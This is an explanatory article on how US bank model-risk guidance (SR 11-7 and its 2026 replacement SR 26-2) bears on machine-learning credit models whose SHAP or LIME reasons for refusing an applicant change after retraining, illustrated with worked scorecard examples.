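# Bank model risk management guidance and unstable explanations of machine-learning credit models

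## What are a credit model, an explanation and model risk?

A credit model is a statistical model that estimates how likely a borrower is to default, which usually means falling 90 days or more behind on payments. Banks use the estimate to decide who gets a loan or a card. Many lenders use points scorecards, which anyone can check by hand. Others use machine-learning models, which often predict better but which nobody can read directly. For those models, banks compute explanations, which are accounts of how far each input pushed one applicant's estimate up or down. A US lender that refuses an applicant must state its principal reasons in an adverse action notice, and it can draw those reasons from computed explanations. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) examines this practice.

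Banks refit their credit models from time to time. The new model can be as accurate as the old one and still produce different reasons for refusing the same applicant. Bank supervisors expect banks to manage model risk, which is the potential for harm from decisions based on a model that is wrong or misused. It is not obvious whether a change in reasons counts as model risk.

### From an application to a decision

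Suppose an applicant has a monthly income of 4,000, card balances at 55 per cent of their limits, and debt payments and living costs that take up 60 per cent of income. The applicant has no mortgage and made one payment 30 to 59 days late in the past two years. Each of these inputs is called a feature. In *When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?*, Poretschkin (2026) built two scorecards from a public dataset of 150,000 borrowers and published all the points, so anyone can score this applicant.

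To build a scorecard, a developer cuts each feature into bands and gives each band a weight of evidence. This is the logarithm of the share of non-defaulters who fall in the band, $p_0$, over the share of defaulters who do, $p_1$:

$$\text{WoE} = \ln\frac{p_0}{p_1}$$

The value for one late payment is −0.882, which means that such a record is about 2.4 times as common among defaulters as among other borrowers. A logistic regression then fits one coefficient per feature, and the developer rescales the result so that 20 extra points double the odds of repayment. If late payments were the only feature, one late payment would lower the score by about 25 points. Because late payments overlap with the other features, the fitted coefficient is roughly one half, and the printed figure is −13.

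A decision-tree algorithm chose the bands for one of the two scorecards. The applicant loses 13 points on this scorecard for the late payment, 12 for the card balances, 5 for the debt load and 3 for income, and gains 9 for having no worse arrears, for a total of −24. About 6.7 per cent of the borrowers in the training data defaulted, or odds of 14 to 1 in favour of repayment. If a score of zero represents those average odds, a score of −24 represents odds of about 6 to 1, or a 14 per cent probability of default. The bank compares that probability with its cut-off and refuses the loan if the cut-off is 8 per cent.

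Boosted trees replace the table of points with a sum of decision trees. A single tree sorts applicants through a series of splits, say on whether card use exceeds 50 per cent and then on whether there are any late payments, and assigns a number to each final group. Boosting adds trees one after another. *Statistical stability indices for LIME* (Visani, Bagli and colleagues, 2020) uses a credit-risk model in which the training procedure picks each new tree, and its weight in the sum, to reduce the error left by the earlier trees. The applicant's numbers from all the trees add up to the log odds of default, which convert to a probability, and the cut-off works as before. A neural network instead calculates the probability by computing weighted sums of the features, applying a simple non-linear function to each sum, and feeding the results into further sums.

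In either kind of model, how much a given level of card use lowers the score can depend on the rest of the file. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026) point out in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* that a scorecard gives 85 per cent utilisation the same weight of evidence in a fifteen-year file with no missed payments as in a two-year file with recent ones. Boosted trees can weight it differently in the two files. This flexibility helps them predict, but it also means they have no column of points to read.

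Two measures of accuracy are common in this field. The AUC (or AUROC) is the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen non-defaulter, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability of default and the outcome, counting default as 1 and repayment as 0, so lower is better. Both measures depend only on predictions and outcomes, so two models can tie on both while relying on different features.

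Lenders retrain models because the conditions that produced the data change. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) lists changes in products, clients, data relevance and market conditions among the things to monitor, and treats recalibration or redevelopment as possible responses when performance declines. Retraining here means fitting the same kind of model again, either on new data or on the same data with a different seed, the number that fixes the random choices made in training.

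### Shapley values, SHAP and LIME

An attribution is an explanation that gives each feature a share of one prediction. The most common way to compute the shares comes from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 a rule for dividing a total among the players who jointly produced it. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, applied the rule to model predictions under the name SHAP. With $d$ features, the Shapley value of feature $i$ is

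$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq [d]\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

Here $v(S)$ is the model's expected output when only the features in the set $S$ are known. The bracket is the change in that output when feature $i$ is also known. The fraction in front averages that change over every possible order of revealing the features.

Suppose a model uses only two features, the late payment and the card balances, and the average default probability is 7 per cent. Learning only about the late payment raises it to 11 per cent, learning only about the card balances raises it to 9, and learning both raises it to 17. The late payment adds 4 percentage points if it comes first and 8 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, 6. The card balances add 2 or 6, so their value is 4. The two values sum to 10, the difference between 7 and 17.

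Lundberg and Lee showed that, among attributions that add up in this way, only Shapley values meet three conditions. The shares must sum to the prediction. A missing feature must get a share of zero. If a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination, its share must not fall. The theorem determines how to divide the total once $v$ is fixed, but it doesn't define what it means for a feature to be unknown, and much of the trouble with SHAP comes from that ambiguity.

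A credit model needs a value for every feature, so SHAP software fills in the unknown ones from background data, a sample of other borrowers' records. To estimate $v$ for the late payment alone, the software keeps the applicant's late payment, takes the income, balances and other values from each background record, and averages the model's outputs. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used 100 background records in its main tests because the official SHAP tutorials commonly do. An exact calculation also needs $2^{d-1}$ feature sets per feature, which is 32 for a six-feature scorecard and more than 500 million for a model with thirty features. General-purpose versions such as Kernel SHAP therefore evaluate a sample of the sets and estimate the Shapley values by weighted regression.

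The choice of background, meaning the group an applicant is compared with, can change the explanation even when the model and the applicant stay the same. Sudjianto and Burakov give the example of a simulated applicant with a recent serious delinquency and 53 per cent utilisation. The delinquency is the largest single factor in the shortfall in score when the applicant is compared with a broad sample of applicants who narrowly passed. Revolving credit becomes the largest factor when the comparison is with passing applicants who have more similar delinquency histories and whose utilisation averages 27 per cent. Neither result is an error, because each explains the shortfall relative to a different group.

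LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced, works from the neighbourhood of the case. The software generates many altered copies of the applicant's record, runs the model on each, and gives more weight to copies that resemble the original. It then fits a small linear model $g$ to the results by minimising

$$\sum_{z}\pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z)\bigr)^2$$

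where $f$ is the credit model and $\pi_x(z)$ is the closeness of copy $z$ to the applicant $x$. The coefficients of $g$ are the explanation. The user has to decide how quickly closeness fades with distance, and there is no theorem to settle it. Lundberg and Lee showed that LIME's usual weights do not reproduce Shapley values, so its shares need not sum to the prediction.

Both methods explain one decision, not the whole model. Ribeiro and colleagues warn that features that matter overall may not matter in a particular case, and vice versa. For example, late payments may be the strongest predictor across a portfolio, but they cannot be why the bank refused someone who has never paid late. To explain the whole model, Ribeiro and colleagues select a varied set of cases and present their individual explanations together. Analysts also average the size of each feature's attributions over many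 applicants. This average can stay stable while individual explanations move in opposite directions, so a stable overall ranking is weak evidence about the reasons any one applicant receives.

### Model risk, guidance and the examiner

The Federal Reserve's 2026 guidance defines model risk as the potential for "adverse financial consequences" from the use of models. These consequences can arise when a model is wrong, for instance when it estimates a 14 per cent risk of default for good customers whose actual risk is 5 per cent, or when a bank uses an accurate model for a product or population it was not built for. Because the definition covers only financial consequences, a misleading reason given to an applicant counts as model risk only when it costs the bank money, for example through a penalty or a bad lending decision caused by the same misunderstanding, even though the applicant is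 harmed either way.

The guidance is not legally binding. Banks are bound by laws that Congress passes, such as the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, and by rules that agencies write under those laws, such as Regulation B, which requires lenders to give reasons for a refusal. Supervisory guidance sets out what an agency regards as good practice. The Federal Reserve's *Role of Supervisory Guidance* (2021), itself a binding rule, commits the Board to issue no enforcement action or formal criticism for "non-compliance" with guidance, though examiners may still cite it as an example of sound conduct. Two public-interest groups opposed the rule, one arguing that banks would feel freer to ignore guidance. The Board answered that its powers over safety and soundness were unchanged. Under the 2026 model guidance, too, supervisors will not criticize a bank merely for ignoring the guidance, but they may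 act if poor management of model risk leads to a breach of law or an unsafe practice.

Bank examiners apply this guidance. The Federal Reserve's *About Bank Supervision* lists the three federal agencies that employ them: the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) and, for national banks, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC). According to the Federal Reserve's *How Federal Reserve Supervisors Do Their Jobs* (2023), examiners choose what to review, request documents, test the bank's processes, interview staff and report in writing. They call a weakness that the bank must fix a "matter requiring attention" and later check that the bank has fixed it. If the bank does not respond, examiners can lower its rating, or the agency can take enforcement action.

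A joint rule in force since 2 November 2026 raised the threshold for such a finding, according to the OCC's summary, *Unsafe or Unsound Practices and Matters Requiring Attention* (2026). OCC and FDIC examiners may now issue one only for an actual violation of banking-related law, or for an imprudent practice that has caused or could reasonably be expected to cause material financial harm, or that threatens the deposit insurance fund. They can raise lesser concerns as "supervisory observations", and the bank decides whether to change anything in response. Opponents argued that weak policies and documentation are early signs of financial trouble, but the agencies replied in the Federal Register (2026) that this did not match their supervisory experience. The Federal Reserve did not join the rule but adopted comparable standards through guidance, according to the law firm Crowell's client alert,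 *OCC and FDIC Redefine "Unsafe or Unsound Practices"* (2026). Examiners would probably raise an explanation that shifts after retraining as an observation, if at all, unless it had also led to a legal violation or a material loss.

### One refused applicant, two sets of reasons

Poretschkin's other scorecard uses the same data, but a person chose its bands and features. Its AUC is 0.8502, against 0.8517 for the scorecard with tree-chosen bands. Here is how the same applicant scores on both.

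| Feature | Applicant | Tree-chosen bands | Hand-chosen bands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payments 30–59 days late | 1 | −13 | −14 |
| Card balances as share of limits | 55% | −12 | 0 |
| Debt payments and living costs as share of income | 60% | −5 | not in card |
| Monthly income | 4,000 | −3 | −2 |
| Real-estate loans | 0 | not in card | −3 |
| Payments 60–89 days late | 0 | +3 | +3 |
| Payments 90 or more days late | 0 | +6 | +6 |
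| **Total** | | **−24** | **−10** |

On the assumption used earlier, the totals correspond to default probabilities of about 14 and 9 per cent, so a bank with an 8 per cent cut-off would refuse the applicant either way. Suppose the bank reports the three features with the most negative points. With tree-chosen bands, the reasons are the late payment, the card balances and the debt load. With hand-chosen bands, they are the late payment, the lack of a real-estate loan, and income. From the first list, the applicant would conclude that they should pay down the cards. Card use is missing from the second list because the hand-chosen band runs from 30 to 60 per cent and averages out to zero, whereas the algorithm happened to cut at 50.

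This is **explanation instability**, in which the explanation of the same case changes between equally accurate models. This pair shows it easily, because the two developers' methods differed by more than a new random seed or a fresh year of data. But unlike in most examples, the explanations are read directly from the scorecards' points, not estimated, so the whole difference between them comes from the models.

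**Explainer randomness** can produce different explanations from a single model. Hwang and colleagues describe Alice, an applicant whom a neural network trained on German credit data rejects with high confidence. One SHAP run ranked credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration highest. A second run on the same model and application ranked savings, checking account and credit history highest. Only the random sampling inside the explainer had changed. A larger background sample can reduce this variation. Fixing the explainer's seed makes a run repeatable, but only by selecting one of many possible draws. Neither step would help the applicant with the two scorecards.

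**Disagreement between explanation methods** can arise without any randomness. SHAP and LIME define a feature's share differently, so they can rank the same applicant's features differently on the same model. Deliberately changing the comparison group, as Sudjianto and Burakov did in their simulation, can also change the ranking. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, compared six methods across four datasets and found that they often disagreed. Of the practitioners they interviewed, 84 per cent had encountered such disagreements in their daily work, and the researchers found no principled approach that practitioners used to resolve them.

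## What did SR 11-7 ask of validators and model documents?

For fifteen years, US bank examiners judged how banks managed their models against a 21-page text, *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011). The Federal Reserve and the OCC issued it on 4 April 2011, as SR 11-7 and Bulletin 2011-12 respectively. The Federal Reserve's cover letter, *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), applied it to every banking organisation the Federal Reserve supervised, with allowance for size and complexity. The FDIC adopted the text in June 2017, according to the OCC's bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026). That bulletin withdrew the text on 17 April 2026 in favour of new joint guidance, SR 26-2.

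OCC guidance from 2000 concentrated on validation. SR 11-7, issued in 2011, also covered how banks develop, use and govern models. It did not mention machine learning or explanations of individual decisions, so anyone applying it to a retrained credit model had to work from its general terms.

### Models and model risk

The agencies defined a model as a quantitative method that applies statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories to turn input data into quantitative estimates. A points scorecard and a set of boosted trees both met this definition, and credit underwriting came first in the agencies' list of uses. Validation had to cover all three components of a model: the one that brought in data and assumptions, the one that produced the estimates, and the reporting component that turned the estimates into useful business information.

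Under SR 11-7, a bank could have listed explanation software such as SHAP as a model in its own right, because it takes in data and produces numerical estimates. A bank could also have treated it as the reporting component of the credit model, because it turns a probability into reasons that staff can use. The agencies did not address the question, but the software was subject to validation either way.

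The 2011 definition of model risk was wider than the 2026 one because it included poor business decisions and damage to the bank's reputation as well as financial loss. Under the 2011 definition, a bank that gave applicants misleading reasons could have had a model risk problem before it lost any money.

As in the 2026 guidance, model risk under SR 11-7 came mainly from errors in the model, such as a badly chosen sample or a coding mistake, or from misuse of a sound model. A bank might misuse a model knowingly, by applying a credit-card model to car loans, or without noticing, because its customers' behaviour had changed. Attributions raise the possibility of misuse in particular, because a bank may build and test a model to predict default, then use it to tell applicants why it refused them without checking that the model suits that purpose.

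### Effective challenge

SR 11-7's guiding principle was effective challenge, meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who can find a model's limits and get it changed. These people need incentives to challenge the model, which are stronger when they did not build it and have no stake in its approval. They also need enough technical skill to argue with the developers, and they need influence. The agencies suggested judging influence by whether the bank had changed models, or restricted their use, after a validation. Developers could do some of the validation work themselves if an independent party reviewed it critically and did further checks.

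The agencies did not expect a model's users to provide all of this challenge. Users focus on what affects their own measured performance, and they are less likely to dispute a result that favours them. If the default rate holds steady after a model is retrained, a lending manager has little reason to ask why refusal letters now cite card balances instead of income. Under the 2011 guidance, validation staff would most likely have had to ask that question.

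### The three elements of validation

The Federal Reserve and OCC divided validation into conceptual soundness, ongoing monitoring and outcomes analysis.

To assess **conceptual soundness**, the quality of a model's design, validators reviewed the evidence for the chosen method and variables, compared the approach with alternatives, and checked whether the development data resembled the bank's own portfolio. The agencies expected documented evidence for all model choices, including the specific calculations.

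Sensitivity analysis belonged mainly to this element. Where it suited the model, banks were to make small changes to inputs and parameter values and check that the outputs moved within an expected range. An unexpectedly large movement could indicate an unstable model. On the scorecard with tree-chosen bands, for example, a validator could raise an applicant's card balances from 49 to 51 per cent of their limits, crossing the cut at 50, and check whether the resulting drop in score made sense. Changing several inputs together could expose interactions, which matter more in boosted trees because the effect of card use can depend on the rest of the applicant's credit file. If the results were poor, management could modify the model, rely on it less, limit its use or develop another approach.

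SR 11-7 asked banks to start ongoing monitoring when a model went into use. Staff should check that the data feeds were still accurate and that nobody had changed the code without approval. They should also track overrides, cases where a person overruled the model. If overrides were frequent, or consistently improved on the model's results, the model probably needed revision.

Monitoring also included benchmarking, which meant comparing the model's inputs and outputs with those of another model or data source, such as a vendor's model or credit bureau data. The agencies expected banks to investigate discrepancies, but noted that these could come from differences in the benchmark's data or methods rather than an error in the bank's model. Close agreement was evidence in the model's favour, though the agencies warned against taking too much comfort from it.

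**Outcomes analysis** compared a model's predictions with what later happened. Its main form, back-testing, used data from a period not used to build the model. Defaults take time to appear, so the agencies also wanted early-warning measures that began soon after launch. When a bank adjusted a model to take in new data, the agencies expected it to test both versions against the same outcomes. If the adjusted version did not outperform the original, it probably needed further changes before replacing it.

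A bank can't check explanations against outcomes. A year after granting a loan, it knows whether the borrower defaulted, but nothing that happened in that year shows whether card balances or income was the right reason for the score. If the bank refused the applicant, it usually doesn't observe repayment either. Outcomes analysis was therefore the least useful of the three elements for addressing explanation instability, even though it contained SR 11-7's most direct discussion of retraining.

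### Reviews, inventories and vendor models

The agencies asked banks to review each model at least once a year to decide whether it was working as intended and whether the existing validation was sufficient. This review was less than a full validation and could simply affirm earlier work. In 2025 the OCC clarified that its guidance did not "require community banks to perform annual model validation". The agencies considered full validation at some fixed interval good practice, and they also called for validation when a model was materially changed or redeveloped.

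SR 11-7 also asked each bank to keep a firm-wide inventory of models in use, in development or recently retired. Each entry described the model's purpose, inputs, outputs and restrictions, when the bank last updated it, and how long the bank expected it to remain valid. A variation that warranted separate validation got its own entry. A bank that retrained a model therefore listed it as a new model if it thought enough had changed to warrant separate validation, and otherwise only updated the date on the existing entry.

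Banks that bought models from vendors had the same duties, with some adjustments. The vendor was to supply test results, evidence about the design and a clear account of the model's limitations, and the bank was to monitor the model against its own borrowers' outcomes. Because vendors often withhold code, the agencies accepted that banks might have to rely more on sensitivity analysis and benchmarking. Those tools help less with explanation instability, because a bank can vary the inputs to a purchased score and watch the result, but it can't retrain the model to see whether the reasons would change unless the vendor cooperates.

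### The documentation standard

Documentation had to be detailed enough that "parties unfamiliar with a model can understand how the model operates", along with its limitations and key assumptions. The agencies reasoned that staff leave, auditors need to trace decisions, and banks have to track validators' recommendations. They conceded that developers who know a model well may not see the value of documenting it, and told banks to give them incentives to do so. Developers were to keep the documents up to date as the model changed.

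A scorecard's table of points mostly meets this standard. For boosted trees, a document on "how the model operates" might describe the training procedure, the data and the settings, all of which can stay the same through a retraining. Or it might describe what the fitted model does, for instance that card balances weigh most heavily for applicants with short credit histories. A newcomer to the model would want the second description, but retraining can make it false. The 2011 text did not specify which one a bank had to write, so a bank that described only the procedure could retrain every quarter without its document going out of date.

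### How supervisors applied the text to machine learning

In March 2021 the OCC, Federal Reserve, FDIC, Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) and National Credit Union Administration (NCUA) asked the industry how it was managing these problems. Their *Request for Information and Comment on Financial Institutions’ Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) defined explainability as how an AI approach uses inputs to produce outputs, and distinguished a model's overall functioning from how it reaches an individual result. The agencies tied explainability to conceptual soundness, reasoning that managers who can't see how a model works may be unable to judge how it will behave in unforeseen circumstances.

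Several of the seventeen questions dealt with issues close to explanation instability. Question 2 asked how banks use "post-hoc" methods, which include SHAP and LIME, to evaluate conceptual soundness, and what those methods' limitations are. Question 15 asked how lenders that use AI identify the reasons for refusing credit. Question 8 asked how banks know that models that update themselves are operating as intended when the same inputs produce different outputs over time. None of the questions asked about unstable explanations, a variation on that last problem in which the inputs and the estimate stay roughly the same but the reasons differ.

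The FDIC's *Request for Information and Comment on Financial Institutions’ Use of Artificial Intelligence* page lists 49 submissions, including some from banks, software companies, consumer groups and the German supervisor BaFin. The Bank Policy Institute (2021), which represents large US banks, argued that the 2011 guidance was flexible enough to cover AI and that new rules were unnecessary. It wrote that its members were already applying the guidance to explainability and dynamic updating. The letter's statement of principles lists the two as separate risks and does not address how an update might affect an explanation.

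Doshi-Velez (2021), a Harvard computer scientist, thought the framework needed a more practical definition of explainability and better standards for continuous monitoring. She compared what was missing to a car's "Check Engine" light. TruEra's *US financial regulators signal their focus on AI*, a software vendor's summary of its own reply, also recommended extending explainability from development to monitoring in production. TruEra had a commercial interest in that answer, as the banks had in theirs. But monitoring would address a real weakness, because a bank that examines explanations only when it first approves a model won't notice when they change.

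In August 2021, the OCC gave its examiners more specific instructions in *Model Risk Management* (2021), a booklet in its examination handbook that reprinted the 2011 guidance with commentary. The booklet defined explainability as the extent to which people reasonably understand an AI system's decision processes and outcomes. It placed explainability within conceptual soundness, among the limitations to consider when assessing assumptions and variables. How much explainability a bank needed depended on the use and the risk. The OCC gave credit underwriting as an example of a significant use, which called for a "thorough understanding of how the model arrived at its conclusions". Practitioners seem to have held a similar view. The Institute of International Finance (IIF, 2021) reported that summer that firms saw a greater need for explanation as the stakes rose, especially in decisions about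 people such as credit scoring.

Examiners were to discuss with managers how the bank explored different ways of understanding its models, what limitations it had found and how it compensated for them. The handbook's questionnaire reduced this to one yes-or-no question about whether management considers transparency and explainability for complex models. A bank could truthfully answer yes based on one set of SHAP charts from one training run.

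### An equally accurate model with different reasons

Suppose that in 2022 a bank switched from the scorecard with hand-chosen bands, described earlier, to the one whose bands an algorithm chose. The AUC rises by only 0.0015, but card balances and debt load replace two of the three reasons in the refused applicant's letter.

New bands and new features amount to redevelopment, so the 2011 text called for validation before the switch. It is less clear whether a routine refit of boosted trees needed validation, because the agencies did not define a material change and the OCC handbook's commentary said only that material changes "may warrant validation". A bank that judged materiality by accuracy alone could have approved the refit without comparing the reasons produced before and after it.

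Taken literally, the clause on adjusted models advised against adopting a retrained model that only matched its predecessor. If the old model has deteriorated on recent borrowers, a new one that restores the former accuracy outperforms it, and the switch is justified even if the reasons given for its decisions change. A bank that has only rerun the training with a different seed has no gain to offset the disruption, so the clause favoured keeping the old model. However, the agencies set no minimum margin of improvement, so a bank could have cited the 0.0015 gain in AUC to justify switching.

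Sensitivity analysis came nearest to the problem in spirit. Let $f_\theta(x)$ be the estimate for applicant $x$ from a model with parameters $\theta$, such as a scorecard's points. The text asked banks to check that

$$f_{\theta}(x+\delta)-f_\theta(x)\quad\text{and}\quad f_{\theta+\varepsilon}(x)-f_\theta(x)$$

stayed within an expected range for small $\delta$ and $\varepsilon$. Explanation instability is a difference between attributions, $\phi(f_{\theta'},x)-\phi(f_\theta,x)$, where $\theta'$ comes from retraining. To apply the clause, a validator would have had to count attributions as model outputs. The validator would also have had to treat retraining as a small change, although it can replace every tree in the model.

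SR 11-7 gave some basis for counting reasons for refusal as outputs, or at least as reports. The Federal Reserve and OCC wanted validators to verify that reports derived from model outputs were accurate, complete and informative. A list of reasons is arguably such a report, but this check would not have caught the change. Each list follows exactly from the points on its own scorecard, so it is an accurate report of the model in use at the time.

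The duty to justify modelling choices applied more strongly. A validator could have asked why the new scorecard splits card balances at 50 per cent when the old one used a band from 30 to 60, and how that choice affects the applicants in between. The developer would have had to document an answer. For a random seed, the developer could have given no substantive reason, since one seed is as good as another. An honest model document would have recorded that the reasons for some refusals depend on an arbitrary choice.

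That dependence is a limitation, and the duty to document limitations was probably the strongest basis in the guidance for raising explanation instability. The duty applied to any known weakness relevant to how the bank used the model, and the bank used this model to give reasons. But someone had to find the weakness before the bank could document it, and the agencies never asked banks to compare explanations before and after retraining. A validator could have cited several clauses to support making that comparison, but a bank could have skipped it without directly contradicting any of them. The guidance, the handbook's discussion of explainability and the request for information also did not indicate how much change in an applicant's reasons would have been too much.

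## What does its 2026 replacement, SR 26-2, say about explanations?

On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the FDIC replaced the 21-page SR 11-7 with the 12-page SR 26-2. The new guidance refers only once to explaining what a model does, in the phrase "interpretability measures", and never mentions explanations that change after retraining. A bank whose reasons for refusing credit have changed in this way therefore still has to rely on more general passages, and SR 26-2 has fewer of them than SR 11-7 did.

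### Which models and which banks

The agencies now define a model as a "complex quantitative method, system, or approach" that draws on theory from statistics, economics or finance to turn data into estimates. They added "complex" and dropped mathematical theories from the 2011 list of qualifying theories. They also excluded simple arithmetic, such as a spreadsheet calculation, and rule-based software with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it. According to *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), a client memo by the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell, the change appears intended to reduce the number of systems covered and to help banks that were unsure whether particular tools counted as models.

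Boosted trees are clearly models. A points scorecard probably is too, because a statistical method produced the points, even though adding them up is simple arithmetic. The software that produces the reasons is a harder case. SHAP rests on a rule from game theory, which a bank could call mathematics. An examiner could answer that economists often use game theory, and that Kernel SHAP estimates its values by regression. The final step, picking the most negative attributions and matching each one to a sentence in the refusal letter, follows fixed rules and looks much like the software the agencies excluded.

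This mattered less under SR 11-7, because the reporting component counted as part of the model and validation had to cover it. The agencies left the division of models into components out of SR 26-2, so a bank can now more easily argue that its validators don't need to review the explanation software.

The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The Federal Reserve and OCC set no size threshold in their 2011 guidance, and the FDIC set one of $1 billion when it adopted that guidance in 2017. Sullivan & Cromwell note that the $30 billion figure seems to match the OCC's dividing line for community banks. The guidance may still apply to a smaller bank if it has many complex models or does business outside traditional community banking. A plausible example is a $5 billion bank that uses boosted trees to approve online loans nationwide.

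A footnote in the Federal Reserve's text excludes generative AI, which produces text and other content, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some autonomy, from the guidance. The agencies called both "novel and rapidly evolving". Other AI models stay in scope, including the boosted trees and neural networks that estimate default. If a bank computes attributions for a boosted-tree model and then has a language model write them up as a letter to the applicant, SR 26-2 covers the credit model but not the language model. The agencies still expect the bank's general risk management to govern the language model. Stanley (2026), in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, likewise argues that banks must manage these systems' risks without waiting for guidance.

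### How a bank ranks its models

The Federal Reserve and the other agencies want banks to put most effort into the models that matter most. A model's materiality depends on its exposure and purpose. Exposure is how much the model's output influences business decisions, which a bank can measure by the size of the portfolio. Purpose is a judgement about why the bank has the model. The bank then considers materiality when it assesses the model's inherent risk, which comes from its assumptions, its complexity, the quality of its inputs and the limits of its data.

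A boosted-tree model that decides most of a bank's card applications would rank high on all of these. If management considers a model immaterial, the bank may only need to identify it, monitor its performance and watch for conditions that would make it material.

A bank could place explanation software at either end of the scale. The software doesn't approve applicants or commit money, so the bank could rate its exposure near zero. But the bank uses it to meet a legal duty to give reasons, and the agencies generally regard models that help meet regulatory requirements as riskier. That statement is probably the strongest support in SR 26-2 for a validator who wants the software tested, provided the bank accepts that the software is a model.

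The agencies also ask banks to consider risk in aggregate, including risk from models that share assumptions, data or methods. A bank might explain its card, car-loan and overdraft models with the same SHAP code and background sample. A poorly chosen sample would then distort the explanations for all three models.

### "Interpretability measures"

SR 26-2 comes closest to addressing explanations in its discussion of conceptual soundness. The agencies accept that validators may need to examine the theory behind some models. For others, the Federal Reserve's text suggests that alternatives "such as interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models" could work better in practice.

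This makes sense for machine learning. A validator can ask whether lending experience supports using debt load in a scorecard, but nobody has a theory of why a particular tree in a boosted model splits applicants at one income and not another. Examining how the finished model behaves is therefore more useful. However, the agencies did not specify which models the alternative suits or require it for any of them.

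The agencies did not define an interpretability measure either. The term could cover SHAP values for individual applicants, an average of those values over a portfolio, or a chart of how the score changes with card use. The agencies also did not specify how many applicants to examine, how many times to run the explainer, or what counts as a good result.

For the applicant with two scorecards, the result depends on which measure the validator chooses. The late payment loses the applicant the most points on both cards, so a validator who compares only the leading reason finds complete agreement. If the validator compares the top three reasons instead, only the late payment appears on both lists. Either comparison would count as an interpretability measure, and so would a set of attributions from the current model alone, which gives the validator nothing to compare.

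Benchmarking at least involves two models, so a bank that benchmarks a retrained model against its predecessor can compute both sets of attributions for the same applicants with little extra work. The agencies again did not specify what to compare. The two scorecards have nearly the same AUC, so a validator who compared only AUC would not see the reasons change.

### The other clauses, read against a changed explanation

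Several of the passages that a validator could have cited under SR 11-7 have gone or become weaker.

| Subject | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Small changes to inputs and parameters | Banks were to test their effect where this suited the model | Nothing comparable under development or validation |
| Replacing a model | An adjusted version that did not outperform the original probably needed more work | Banks may adjust or redevelop a model that performs poorly, with no stated test against the old version |
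| Reports drawn from a model | Validators were to verify that they were accurate, complete and informative | Nothing comparable |
| Timing of reviews | At least once a year | Varies with purpose, method, and the frequency and scope of changes |
| Limitations | Banks were to document them | Validators identify them, and monitoring may include reassessing them |

As under SR 11-7, the language on model limitations is the strongest basis for raising concerns about reasons that change with the random seed. The Federal Reserve and the other agencies also describe validation as assessing a model's reliability, but the surrounding passages concern performance. A retrained model that predicts as well as the old one has not deteriorated in that sense, even if its explanations have changed.

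According to SR 26-2's passage on model use, when a bank extends a model beyond its original application, sound practice includes considering further analysis of the new use and its limitations. A bank that built a model to predict default and later used it to produce reasons for refusing credit has arguably extended it in this way. The model's developers could avoid this argument by listing the production of reasons as one of its original purposes. But the guidance also describes testing as evaluating whether a model performs as intended, which would then include giving usable reasons.

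It is less clear what the agencies meant by the "scope" of a model change. Retraining with a new seed changes no design decision, so a developer could call it trivial, but it can also replace every tree in the model. A bank that retrains monthly could cite the same clause to justify either more frequent validation or a lighter check each time.

The agencies kept effective challenge, with its requirements of expertise, independence and influence, but cut most of the supporting detail. Sullivan & Cromwell point out that the 2011 text suggested tying validators' pay to the quality of their reviews, while the new one calls only for "sufficient independence to maintain objectivity". A validator may still question a changed explanation, but the guidance now includes less about how a bank should make that questioning effective.

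#### Documentation

In 2011 the agencies wanted documentation detailed enough for someone unfamiliar with a model to understand how it operates. The corresponding paragraph in the Federal Reserve's new text has two sentences. The first is "Adequate documentation helps to support effective model risk management," and the second lists benefits such as continuity of operations, a record of recommendations and exceptions, and help with repairing models. The agencies no longer specify who must be able to understand the documentation, so each bank has to decide what is adequate.

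A validator could argue under the old standard that the document had to describe the fitted model and so had to change after retraining, but that argument is hard to make under the new paragraph.

Some of the older duty remains elsewhere in the guidance. Validating conceptual soundness still involves "assessing and documenting" a model's design, including key modelling choices, assumptions and data selection. Splitting card balances at 50 per cent of limits is a modelling choice that affects the reasons an applicant receives, so a validator could expect a written justification. A developer would probably deny that a random seed is a *key* choice, but that denial is less convincing if the bank has found that the seed changes the reasons in its letters.

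### What force the guidance has

SR 26-2 contains no enforceable standards, and supervisors will not criticize a bank for departing from it. SR 11-7 was also formally non-binding, but Sullivan & Cromwell observes that it tied various provisions to "supervisory expectations" and left banks unsure how examiners would treat a departure. The firm thinks the new wording should make banks more confident about departing from the guidance when they have a sound reason.

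The agencies worded the assurance differently. The FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026), a letter to the banks it supervises, states that non-compliance "alone" will not result in criticism. The extra word allows an examiner to mention the guidance alongside another failing. A footnote in the Federal Reserve's version has a similar effect because it still allows supervisory action for violations of law or unsafe or unsound practices that stem from poor management of model risk.

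An unstable explanation is unlikely to qualify as an unsafe or unsound practice, a term the OCC and FDIC defined in the same joint rule that narrowed matters requiring attention. According to Forvis Mazars' *FinReg Focus* (2026), a consultancy's newsletter, an unsafe or unsound practice must make future financial harm likely, whereas a matter requiring attention requires only harm that examiners could reasonably expect. Damage to reputation does not count unless it affects the bank's financial condition.

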